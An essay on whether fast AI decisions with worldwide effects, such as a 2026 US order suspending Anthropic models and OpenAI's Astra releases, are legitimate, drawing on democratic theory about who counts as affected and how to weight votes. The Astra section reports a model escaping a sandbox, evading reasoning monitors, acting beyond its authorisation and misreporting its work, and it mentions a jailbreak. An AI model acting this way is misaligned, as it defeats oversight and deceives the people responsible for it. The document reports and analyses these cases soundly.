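# Global legitimacy of fast AI decisions that affect all of humanity

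## Fast AI decisions with worldwide effects, and what makes a decision legitimate

A handful of companies in a few countries build frontier AI, the most capable general AI models of the day. People in dozens of countries use these models, and what they do with them affects people everywhere. So few companies and governments control the models that one government, a small group of governments or a single company can settle, within days or weeks, a matter that changes the prospects of everyone alive. Whether anyone has the right to do that is a question of legitimacy. Political theorists have mostly studied legitimacy in states that rule their own citizens and can take months or years to pass a law. Much of their work fits poorly when a decision affects people in every country and must be made in two weeks.

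The decisions at issue are whether to train a frontier model, release it, restrict who may use it, share it with chosen parties, or halt work on it. States make these decisions by order, and companies make them in the ordinary course of business. A coalition of states could make them by agreement, which might begin, for example, in the talks on AI between the United States and China. Some are much easier to undo than others. A government can lift a ban on access, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) once copies have spread.

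### The June suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released two models built on much the same technology. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with added limits on sensitive topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic had warned that without those limits people could use Fable 5 to do serious damage.

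Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, the company received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It had to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, or face criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no reason why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of Bloomberg's report. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government was making it recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

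A suspected jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, prompted the letter. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the tip came from Amazon, which believed it could get Mythos-level abilities out of Fable. Anthropic disputed the danger. It said that the trick consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, that this had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses, and that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Outsiders could not weigh the two accounts because the government had published neither the order nor the reason for it, as Just Security noted at the time. The text became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

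The Commerce Department lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, from the licence for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June, eighteen days after the letter, the department lifted the controls on both models.

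Foreign governments and publics had watched all this from outside. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, insisted that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, a Romanian digest of European reactions, reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had shut off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting.

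Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the order in a post reproduced in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, writing that some things matter more than revenue and a company's valuation before it goes public. A defender could also argue that explaining a dangerous flaw in public helps people exploit it. That is a fair argument for delaying an explanation, but a weaker one for keeping other departments out of the decision. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the letter had gone through no interagency review and had needed none. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models.

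### OpenAI's two Astra decisions

OpenAI grades its models against its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. A model is graded Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them. It also receives that grade if it can invent a new attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish when a person gives it only the goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this grade for a coming model named Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

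By 1 September OpenAI was sure. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and took control of the underlying machine, and how it found two previously unknown flaws during a test. The company nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It relied mostly on comparisons with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI set hard tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack as bait. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

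GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, OpenAI disclosed that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did. It also disclosed that, when testers told it to try, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

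Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation, which seems at odds with OpenAI's own result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* mentions this finding while reporting that OpenAI made the opposite decision about the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it. In tests the new model had carried on with projects without asking permission and had misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

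In one month, OpenAI released one model and withheld another based on similar kinds of tests. Its posts mention government agencies and safety organisations that would test Astra, but no outside body that could have blocked it. The US government does sometimes pressure the company. In June, the White House asked it to give GPT-5.6 first to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed but objected to making this the long-term default.

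### Why the time is short

The decision window is the time from learning that someone must choose until events settle the matter. It lasted one evening for Anthropic on 12 June and about four weeks for OpenAI in August.

OpenAI's own risk grades give one measure of the pace that produces such windows. In February 2026 the company deployed the first model it treated as High for cyber risk, and about seven months later, on 1 September, it rated Astra Critical, the next grade up. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the test had leaked into the training data, so it had to build a new one from more recent flaws. The whole step from High to Critical could have happened between two meetings of an annual treaty conference.

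AI may be advancing more slowly than this suggests, which is a good reason to distrust any one company's warning, but it does not make the windows for decisions long. OpenAI set the grades, ran the tests and marked them, so the seven months reflect one firm's judgement of its own products. Anthropic argued in June that people who defend computer systems were already making everyday use of what the government took for an alarming new ability. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for the arrival of general human-level ability was 2047. That survey predates every model described here, and Rost notes that such estimates have been moving earlier. It also concerns general ability, whereas a single dangerous skill is enough to force a decision.

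Pace is only part of the cause, though, because the people deciding often set the schedule. No outside event required OpenAI to release Astra on 3 September. The company had already shown that it could wait by pausing some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by holding back its largest run until 28 August. According to Anthropic, the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The government could have decided then how it would respond to a jailbreak.

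### Two senses of legitimacy, and three things it is not

A decision is legitimate in the normative sense if the decider had the right to decide for others, or if those others have good reason to accept the decision even though they would have chosen differently. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people actually accept it. The protests in Europe are evidence that the June order lacked sociological legitimacy there. They do not prove that Washington had no right to act, since people can resent an order that a government had the right to give. Astra's paying customers clearly accept its release, but their acceptance does not show that OpenAI had the right to expose anyone else to the risk. From here on, "legitimacy" without a qualifier means normative legitimacy.

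Legality is a separate question from legitimacy. The Commerce Department relied on an export control law, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that is a stretch. Under the rules, letting a foreigner inside the United States have a technology counts as exporting it only if someone "releases" the technology to them, and a person who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. Members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the statute's public notice procedure, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), and a customer sued on 23 June. Even if the courts had backed the government on every point, a patient in a British hospital would still have had no vote for the Congress that passed the statutes, so the ruling would not have answered the patient's complaint.

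Justice concerns who gets what. The exemption of 26 June favoured American operators of critical infrastructure, which may seem unfair to operators elsewhere who face the same attackers. If Lutnick had instead shared out access strictly by need, hospital by hospital across the world, the result would have been fairer, but a single cabinet secretary would still have decided who got it, on behalf of people who had no part in appointing him.

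Good results do not make a decision legitimate either. If shelving GPT-6.1 Astra prevented a serious accident, OpenAI chose well, but that does not show it had the authority to decide. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that knowing better than other people is enough to give someone authority over them. Joseph Raz gives results more weight. On his account, as Rost summarises it, an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, provided they can judge its record for themselves. A secret letter resting on unpublished evidence does not meet that condition. OpenAI's published tests come closer, but the company was reporting on itself, which is a serious weakness.

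Other theories of legitimacy make different demands, and some are easier to meet quickly than others. John Rawls asks whether all reasonable citizens could accept the basis on which power is used, and a decider can publish reasons in a day. Philip Pettit asks whether people can contest and control those who hold power over them, even if that power is never misused. Part of this can happen after the decision, if some body hears those affected and can reverse it. Jürgen Habermas wants binding rules to come out of discussion among free and equal citizens, which a decision made within days leaves no time for. Someone who holds Habermas's view will therefore find almost every fast decision illegitimate, while someone who holds Rawls's may accept one if the decider publishes reasons. Much of the disagreement about emergency action on AI stems from this difference.

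### Why openness is not authorisation

When critics object that nobody chose them, companies often point to how much they publish. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) examines the best case for that answer, the 79-page "constitution" in which Anthropic set out in January how its Claude models should think and behave. He praises it as the most sophisticated document of its kind, but notes that it places Anthropic's instructions above those of everyone who uses the model. Publishing it tells people what the company has decided but gives them no way to change those decisions or hold anyone to account.

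Abiri responds to the defence that somebody has to choose, and that Anthropic at least chooses with care, by pointing out that Anthropic had already shown it could ask the public. In 2023 it invited a representative sample of roughly a thousand Americans to propose principles for a model. Their list overlapped with the company's by about half, and the model trained on it showed less social bias and did no worse on language and reasoning tasks. Anthropic's 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that consulting people changes which principles are chosen. It is weaker evidence about authorisation by the world, because everyone in the sample was American and Anthropic kept the power to ignore them.

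Abiri also doubts that voluntary commitments last, citing OpenAI's turn to personalised advertising after it had long called advertising a last resort. The same doubt applies to Astra. OpenAI told the public more about the model's dangers than any law cited in the case required, and it followed its own rule when it shelved the successor. But it could change that rule without a vote by the people who rely on it.

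### What a judge of such a decision has to ask

1. Who is affected? On the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision touches should have a say in it, which for Astra may include people who have never used an AI model but depend on a hospital or a power grid that someone could attack with one.
2. How much say does each of them get? A hospital that loses a tool has more at stake than a casual user.
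3. Can a decision have legitimacy beyond the state at all, when the world has no common electorate or parliament?
4. May anyone impose a risk on everybody, even a small one, for the sake of a benefit? Scientists and officials have faced this before, from the first atomic test to particle colliders.
5. Was there really no time to ask? The decider is usually the one who says so.
6. Who should take part, a few capable states and companies or all states?
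7. How can an agreement become binding within weeks, when treaties commonly take years?
8. What do the deciders owe to the countries and people they left out?
9. Which procedure suits the time available? What is reasonable to demand in four weeks may be impossible in one evening.

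## Working out who is affected

British hospitals were piloting one of Anthropic's models when Washington cut off foreign access in June. Anyone who objects that the hospitals weren't asked is assuming they had a right to a say. American voters could claim that right too, as could anyone a hacker might have attacked with a jailbroken model, and these groups would have wanted different things from Lutnick. Political theorists call the difficulty of sorting such claims the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the demos, meaning the people entitled to take part in a democratic decision.

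A vote cannot settle who belongs to the demos, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote on that question, then who may vote on that decision, and so on without end. The philosopher Arrhenius discusses the case of Northern Ireland in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. Voters there and in the Irish Republic approved the Good Friday Agreement by referendum, while the British government represented voters in Great Britain. An old-style unionist would have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or perhaps only Northern Ireland. An Irish nationalist would call both of those electorates rigged. Both may be sincere democrats, and counting the votes carefully would not resolve their disagreement. Frederick Whelan concluded in a pioneering 1983 paper that democratic theory cannot itself determine the boundaries of the demos.

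In practice, state borders determine the demos, the group entitled to take part in a decision. Arrhenius gives two cases against this. In the first, the US government wants to test a nuclear weapon in the open air, either over Nevada, where the fallout would harm only Americans, or beside the border, where the wind would carry all of it into Mexico. It holds a referendum, and Americans choose the border. If state borders fix the demos, nobody can object that the decision was undemocratic. The second case is real. Sweden built a nuclear power plant at Barsebäck, just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish voters, through their parliament, controlled where it stood and how it ran, while the Danes had hardly any influence, although all of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the plant. A frontier AI company puts much of the world in the Danes' position, since distance gives no protection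 against a cyberattack.

### From a Roman maxim to a test for companies

The usual alternative to drawing the line at borders is to include everyone a decision affects. An early version of this idea, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all", was a rule of private law in the sixth-century law code of the emperor Justinian. The American political scientist Robert Dahl did the most to bring it into modern democratic theory. He wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed concerns about it. Decisions on schools and on zoning affect different residents of the same city, so each might need its own electorate. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A Latin American friend had also told him,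 half seriously, that people in his country should vote in US elections because of how those elections affect it.

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, which introduces a volume of essays on the subject, suggest that some of these supposed absurdities may be strengths. Their first example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting particles into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire does this on his own by firing sulphur into the sky from a giant gun in Texas. Some places get milder weather or escape rising seas, while others get worse storms. Texas officials don't care, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice. Foreign governments send spies, and one sends soldiers. Fung and Gray then ask whether the people harmed abroad should have a say even if the United States were well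 governed and stood to gain, and its people fully backed the billionaire. The all-affected principle gives them one, but a principle based on American citizenship does not.

OpenAI's release of Astra in September was much like this. A single actor, with its own government's tolerance, made a choice that could help people who defend computer systems anywhere and hurt people who depend on badly defended ones. The comparison is imperfect because a climate scientist can at least estimate which regions would get the storms, while nobody could have known on 3 September who the release would harm.

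Dahl's wording covers only governments, so it would not apply to OpenAI. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, argued for extending the principle to private companies, charities, public agencies and foreign states. He reasons that globalisation, privatisation and the contracting out of public services have left states less able to protect their citizens by passing laws, so voting for the national legislature no longer gives people control over much of what happens to them. He acknowledges that this reading of the facts is controversial, and that someone who rejects it has no reason to accept the extension. His reading seems correct for frontier AI. British voters control the British parliament, which had no power over either the June order or the Astra release.

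### Goodin's argument for a worldwide demos

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin takes the principle to its limit. He reasons that a vote cannot decide who belongs to the demos, because the demos has to exist before it can vote. Nationality and shared territory seem like possible criteria because neighbours' lives are entangled, but then the entanglement is what matters, and territory is only a stand-in for it. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he adds that living close together used to make people's dealings more frequent, more varied, deeper and more certain. People now have such dealings with others on the far side of the world. If entangled interests justify giving neighbours a vote, they also justify giving one to distant people.

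Goodin says it is incoherent to give a decision to the people it actually affects. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) explains why with a choice between two options, each of which would change the situation of a different group. The problem is circular, because the affected people can't be identified until the decision is made. In an invented AI case, a country must either publish a model's weights or keep them secret. Publishing them would expose some hospitals to new attackers and affect no one else. Keeping them secret would ruin some small software firms that had planned to build on the weights, and leave the hospitals as they were.

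- If only the hospitals vote, they choose secrecy. Secrecy affects only the firms, so the firms should have voted instead.
- If only the firms vote, they choose publication. Publication affects only the hospitals, so the hospitals should have voted instead.
- If both vote, one option wins, and one of the two groups turns out to have had no right to vote.

In this example, no electorate matches the people its decision affects. Changing who votes can change the outcome, and therefore who is affected.

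Goodin proposes including everyone whom any of the options might affect, so that the hospitals and the firms both vote whatever happens. But choosing which options to list is also a decision, and an option left off the list, such as giving the weights only to vetted hospitals and firms, would have affected other people. The test must therefore cover every option that anyone could have put on any agenda. Lagerspetz points out that money or time spent on one thing could have gone to something else, so every use of either possibly affects everybody. Goodin accepts this result and writes that in principle we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ...". He concedes that this is not feasible and asks which workable arrangements would come closest to it.

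The argument depends mostly on the step from the listed options to every conceivable agenda, which is also the easiest step to reject, because fixing the options already removes the circularity in the hospital example. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, words the test more cautiously than his conclusion suggests, as covering those who would *probably* be affected by some possible decision on some possible agenda. But rejecting the step changes less for a frontier model than for a local school board. OpenAI's realistic options in August were to release Astra, to release it with restrictions, or to hold it back. If it really could break into many well-defended systems, then at least one of those options endangered anyone who relies on a hospital, a bank or a power grid, so the listed options alone affected most of the world's population.

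Some of the people affected have not been born yet, which matters especially for open weights because nobody can recall them. Goodin accepts that future people's interests count and that future people cannot vote. He compares them to children and heirs, for whom societies appoint guardians. Lagerspetz thinks this stretches the principle too far. He says a guardian whom the unborn never chose may improve a decision, but the unborn still have not taken part in it.

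### Subjection and coercion

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people a decision binds. It has a better historical pedigree. When Olympe de Gouges told the French revolutionaries that women who could go to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature, she was appealing to the fact that women had to obey the law and could be executed under it. The principle also appears to avoid Goodin's circle, since a state knows who is under its jurisdiction before it decides which law to pass.

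The all-subjected principle has two versions. In one, a person is subject to whoever claims authority to give them orders. In the other, a person is subject to whoever coerces them by threatening a penalty for disobedience. Many theorists focus on coercion by states, which can fine, imprison and conscript people. Fung doubts that state coercion deserves special treatment, because an employer's power over a worker can restrict freedom as severely as a statute does.

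Both versions include more people than their defenders hope. Arrhenius observes that Sweden's seat-belt law binds him even if he never gets into a car, because he would be liable to prosecution if he rode in one without a belt. South African law likewise binds him while he is in Sweden, since he would be liable if he went there and broke it. States also deliberately apply some laws beyond their borders. Goodin notes that they have long claimed the right to prosecute people anywhere who counterfeit their currency, and that many now claim the same right over people who plan terrorism. If this conditional liability counts as subjection, nearly everyone is subject to nearly every state, and this principle also leads to a worldwide demos.

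Someone could reply that only people in real danger of prosecution should count, but the test would then be measuring how much the law is likely to affect a person. Arrhenius concludes that subjection is best seen as a version of the all-affected principle that counts only legal effects. That seems right, and it means the dispute is over which effects matter. The political theorist Mark Warren thinks more than legal effects should count. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), he objects that the subjection test assumes the main task is to make states democratic, when even powerful states no longer control many of the things that shape their citizens' lives.

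### Running the tests on four AI decisions

The table illustrates the differences with particular cases. In these cases, a company starts the training run, publishes the weights and pauses its own work, and a government imposes the access ban. "Coerced" means threatened by a state.

| Test | Training run | Open-weight release | Access ban | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actually affected | Staff, and victims of any accident | Users, and victims of any misuse | Everyone who loses access | Almost nobody, if a non-event has no effects |
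| Probably affected | Owners of systems the model's agents could reach | Users, and people who rely on systems open to attack | Users, and people who rely on them | Customers who wait, and people who escape a risk |
| Possibly affected | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |
| Subjected | The company's staff | Staff, and users who accept a licence | The company and its staff | The company's staff |
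| Coerced | Nobody | Nobody, unless a court enforces the licence | The company | Nobody |

The access ban gives the oddest result. Lutnick's letter threatened only Anthropic. Hospitals, researchers and foreign customers lost access to the model, but the letter didn't order them to do anything. On a strict reading of subjection or coercion, the order wronged at most an American company and its staff, some of them foreigners living under American law without a vote. This leaves out the patient in a British hospital. A defender of the subjection test might say that the patient has a complaint about fairness but no claim to a say. The defender would then have to deny a say to the Mexicans in the nuclear case too, because they were exposed to the fallout without being ordered to do anything.

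These two tests barely apply to voluntary decisions by companies. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave orders only to its own employees. If a government had ordered the same delay, customers would have waited just as long, but the coercion test would have included someone. The coercion test is therefore a poor guide to decisions that private companies make for everyone, though it is a reasonable guide to what companies may demand of governments.

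A pause is a problem for the actual-effects test. Lagerspetz notes that on the standard view of causation, things that don't happen are not links in a causal chain, so a model that nobody releases has affected nobody. That is hard to believe of a model that would have found flaws in hospital software before criminals did. There is also disagreement about whether losing a benefit entitles someone to a say. Lagerspetz takes it as obvious that only harms do, but *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* argues that lost benefits do too. People want a say in order to protect their interests and to govern themselves, and both reasons apply to those who stand to gain as much as to those who stand to lose. If that is correct, the demos for a pause should include both the patients who might have benefited from the delayed model and the people whom the delay protects.

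Another weakness, which training runs expose, is that every test in the table looks at one decision at a time. A run may harm nobody on the day it starts, but it creates the model that forces later choices, and by then the company is in a much stronger position than everyone else. Sean Gray, Fung's co-editor, proposes that influence should follow ongoing relationships of power instead of separate decisions. On his view, British hospitals had a complaint before 12 June, because one foreign official could already switch off their tools.

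That leaves the probable-effects test, which picks out a different and fairly sensible group in each column. Its weakness is that someone has to forecast the effects, and for Astra, OpenAI did most of the forecasting.

### Is the principle too vague, too broad or too easy to abuse?

The oldest complaint about the principle of all affected interests is that it is vague. Almost any decision upsets someone, so the principle needs a way to tell an injury from a mere dislike. Arrhenius gives the example of a person whose disgust at a neighbour's reading or sex life damages his own well-being, but who should still have no power over it. A person who finds the idea of thinking machines repugnant is in a similar position towards a training run, but a person whose clinic loses its records in an attack has plainly been injured. Zoltan Miklosi, in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, makes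 the related objection that people who use the principle to argue for global democracy have not properly explained what is wrong with being affected in the first place.

Warren narrows the interests that count to self-development and self-determination. Self-development is the chance to build the abilities a person needs to realise their potential, and self-determination is the chance to govern one's own life, alone and with others. Food, shelter, education and security bear on these interests, while access to a new film does not. A person's claim to inclusion grows with the threat to these interests, which raises Dahl's worry about unequal votes. Applied to the June order, Warren's version would include the hospital and probably the researchers who were studying the model, but not someone who used Fable to plan holidays. This improves on the possible-effects test, although people will still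 disagree about cases in the middle, such as a translator who had built a business on the model.

A common objection to Goodin's conclusion is that it makes the principle far too broad. People wanted the principle to help them draw boundaries, and it can't do that if it gives everyone a vote on everything. Lagerspetz adds that if all of humanity ought to decide some question but can't, it does not follow that the next largest group should, because whatever made a world vote unworkable, or even wrong, may also count against a national vote. The principle also includes no way to measure which group is closer to the ideal. So nobody can conclude, just because the world could not vote on Astra, that the United States or a coalition of allies should have decided.

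Arrhenius would say that this objection confuses an ideal with a method for making decisions. Utilitarians believe that people should maximise well-being, but they follow rules of thumb such as keeping promises instead of calculating well-being before every action. Similarly, the all-affected principle can be used to rank institutions without holding a world election. Lagerspetz rejects this defence because well-being can, at least in theory, be measured on one scale, whereas inclusion has to be balanced against other values. He is right that the principle cannot produce a complete ranking, but it can still support some comparisons. For example, it favours a decision that the British and Indian governments had a chance to contest over the same decision taken by one cabinet secretary.

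Warren thinks the absurdity comes from assuming that everyone affected in any way should get an equal vote. If people can influence a decision in other ways, such as through legal standing, public argument, protest or representation by an advocacy group, including billions of people does not require giving each of them a vote.

The third complaint, which gets less attention but may matter more in politics, is that the principle can be used to shut out people who are not affected. Jennifer Rubenstein, another contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, calls this the principle's "exclusive face" and uses it against aid organisations whose leaders do not live with the problems they work on. Goodin sees no need to exclude anyone. He says unaffected people have no interest in the result and will vote at random, so their votes cancel out. In Lagerspetz's example, a million unaffected people voting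 at random would split into halves of about 500,000, leaving a thousand affected people to decide.

He doesn't believe it, because people often vote from prejudice or a mistaken idea of their interests. The arithmetic is also doubtful. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the gap between the two sides would typically be around a thousand votes. A thousand affected people who all agreed would then lose about one time in six. If they split 600 to 400, their majority would win only slightly more than half the time.

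Since excluding people can be legitimate, interested parties can abuse it. A company could say that a release affects only its customers, and a government could say that an access ban concerns only national security and therefore only its own citizens. Both statements look like applications of the all-affected principle. The best protection is to let people outside the decider's circle contest the list of those affected, since a list the decider draws up alone is very weak evidence of legitimacy.

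### Valentini's case against any single test

The political philosopher Laura Valentini thinks it is a mistake to look for one principle. *Who Should Decide* (Valentini 2024) separates three questions about any decision: who should make it, how they should go about it, and what they should decide. The interests of affected people nearly always bear on how a decision should be made, but often not on who should make it. In Robert Nozick's example, rejected suitors may be heartbroken, but they get no vote on whom someone marries. Similarly, candidates for a university job are among the people most affected by the appointment, but nobody wants them on the hiring committee.

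She treats subjection in the same way. The police may remove an intruder from her flat even though he had no say in the decision to keep him out. A teacher has authority over pupils even though they do not set the exam. A vote does not always create authority either. If a neighbourhood votes for an expensive scheme to beautify its streets, a resident who ignored the ballot is not obviously obliged to pay.

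Her own experience is the best example. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she could not vote in the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. She thought that Donald Trump's victory would probably affect her more, because she could leave Britain but could not escape an American president's influence. Yet she felt more wronged by her exclusion from the Brexit vote, and she gives two reasons. First, Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, whereas letting the whole world vote in American elections is impracticable. Second, she had moved to Britain on the understanding that European citizenship protected her, so Britain was changing the terms without asking her. She concedes that the second reason is open to dispute, since member states had always had the right to leave.

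Valentini's reasoning fits the June order well. Hospitals that had begun piloting a model on the understanding that they could keep using it have a complaint about changed terms that someone who only hoped to use it someday does not have. The reasoning fits Astra less well, because a person endangered by a stronger hacking tool never had any terms with OpenAI. Valentini would have to explain that person's complaint by other values on her list, such as security and respect for fundamental rights. Her point about feasibility also needs care with AI. Including more people may be infeasible only because the decider chose a short deadline, and a decider should not be able to reduce the number of people it owes a say by hurrying.

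Supporters of the principle reply that it applies only within limits set by individual rights, and Warren adds that letting suitors vote on a marriage would destroy the self-determination that the principle exists to protect. This answers the marriage case but is less convincing about the job, since a candidate gets no place on the hiring committee even when the job matters enormously to their self-development.

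The principle is easiest to defend against Valentini's criticism in the modest role that Fung and Gray call a "tripwire". If a decision damages people's important interests and they had no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, though the investigation may find that some other wrong explains the problem better. Valentini can accept this, since she agrees that deciders should consider affected interests in almost every context. Lagerspetz goes a little further. He argues that anyone whose life a decision significantly affects has, in most contexts, a presumptive right to be heard, through consultation, a complaint, an appeal, a lawsuit, or sometimes a demand that the decider reconsider. He does not believe that being affected can justify an equal vote. He argues that equal votes belong to the citizens of a state because their government acts in the name of all of them, including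 those a particular law will never affect.

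## Deciding how much say each affected person gets

Lagerspetz allows outsiders only a hearing, but many defenders of the all-affected principle want to give them a share in the decision itself, so they have to say how large a share. Hardly anyone would count a hospital's loss in June equally with a holiday planner's, but anyone who says the hospital's patients should count ten times as much has to explain why not five times or fifty.

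Rules for weighting votes matter even though nobody will hold a world referendum on the next frontier model. Any coalition or treaty body that governs AI will need such rules, and they also provide a standard for judging a decision that one official made alone.

### The rules and their formulas

The simplest rule is one person, one vote. If a decision affects N people, then

weight of each person = 1 / N

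The UN General Assembly uses one state, one vote. Each of S states has 1/S of the votes, however many people live there. Sharing a state's vote among its n residents gives

weight of each person = 1 / (S × n)

Under this rule, someone in a country of 10,000 people counts 140,000 times as much as someone in China.

Giving each country's delegate votes in proportion to its population can give people in large countries too much influence. A voter's chance of tipping the result inside a country of n people shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so to give everyone the same influence, a delegate's votes should grow as √n rather than n. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so its delegate would get about twice as many votes. Poland lobbied for a rule of this kind in the EU's Council of Ministers in 2007. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Maaser and Napel, 2015) confirms the square-root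 result when voters' opinions are independent, but finds that proportional votes quickly become fairer once opinion divides along national borders. Opinion on whether the United States should keep its lead in AI would probably divide that way.

These rules ignore how much each person stands to gain or lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose that power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, meaning how differently the available options would affect their interests. Feeling strongly about an issue does not count as a stake. If person i has stake sᵢ,

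weight of person i = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

They treat equal voting as the special case in which everyone's stakes are about equal, as is roughly true in a general election. They also point out that every election so far has used unequal weights, since citizens get one vote and foreigners get none.

Their exact version compares two options, x and y, at a time:

weight of person i = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

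Iᵢ(x) is a number for how well person i's interests fare under option x. The function f rises more and more slowly, so a given improvement counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, each person adds the difference between f(Iᵢ(x)) and f(Iᵢ(y)) to that option's votes. The votes for x minus the votes for y therefore equal the total of f(Iᵢ(x)) over everybody minus the total of f(Iᵢ(y)), and x wins if and only if its total is higher. Because the totals lie on one scale, the vote can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as ordinary majority votes can.

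Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people still have reason to vote when officials already know the stakes, because officials may know how much a choice matters to someone without knowing which option that person prefers. The weights also have to change with each pair of options. In August a hospital may have cared a great deal whether OpenAI released Astra with or without restrictions, but very little whether a restricted release came in September or October.

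Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, defend a different kind of equality. They object to giving people more votes because they have more interests, and propose that everyone should have equal power over the world as a whole. Each person gets the same fixed amount of voting power, the equal quantum, and spreads it over all the decisions that affect them. If qᵢ(d) is the part that person i spends on decision d,

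qᵢ(1) + qᵢ(2) + … + qᵢ(D) = 1

Someone who owns property in both Australia and the United States may vote in both places, but must split the vote between them.

### Angell and Huseby's comparison

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask which of these rules a believer in the all-affected principle should accept. They assume the principle and base it on autonomy, the idea that people should be authors of their own lives and co-authors of the decisions they have to make together. Their own rule, independent proportionality, gives each person a share of the vote equal to sᵢ / (s₁ + … + s_N) in each decision, regardless of the person's voting power in other decisions.

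Their main example has three voters and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one voter, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. Every proposal loses two to one if votes are equal, but passes if votes are proportional to stakes. They give no figures, but if the supporter has a stake of 5 and the others have stakes of 1, the supporter holds five-sevenths of the votes. When all three proposals pass, each voter gains 5 once and loses 1 twice, which leaves everyone 3 points better off than under equal voting, where all three fail.

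Angell and Huseby object to the equal quantum with the example of Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and so have the same interest in Australian immigration law. On Angell and Huseby's reading of the rule, Albert should get less say than Brita in Australia because his French vote already gives him a say in a nuclear-armed state. They call this resource fetishism, meaning that the rule equalises votes without regard to what the votes do for people's lives. They admit that the example is a little speculative, since Goodin and Tanasoca do not explain how to measure a state's power.

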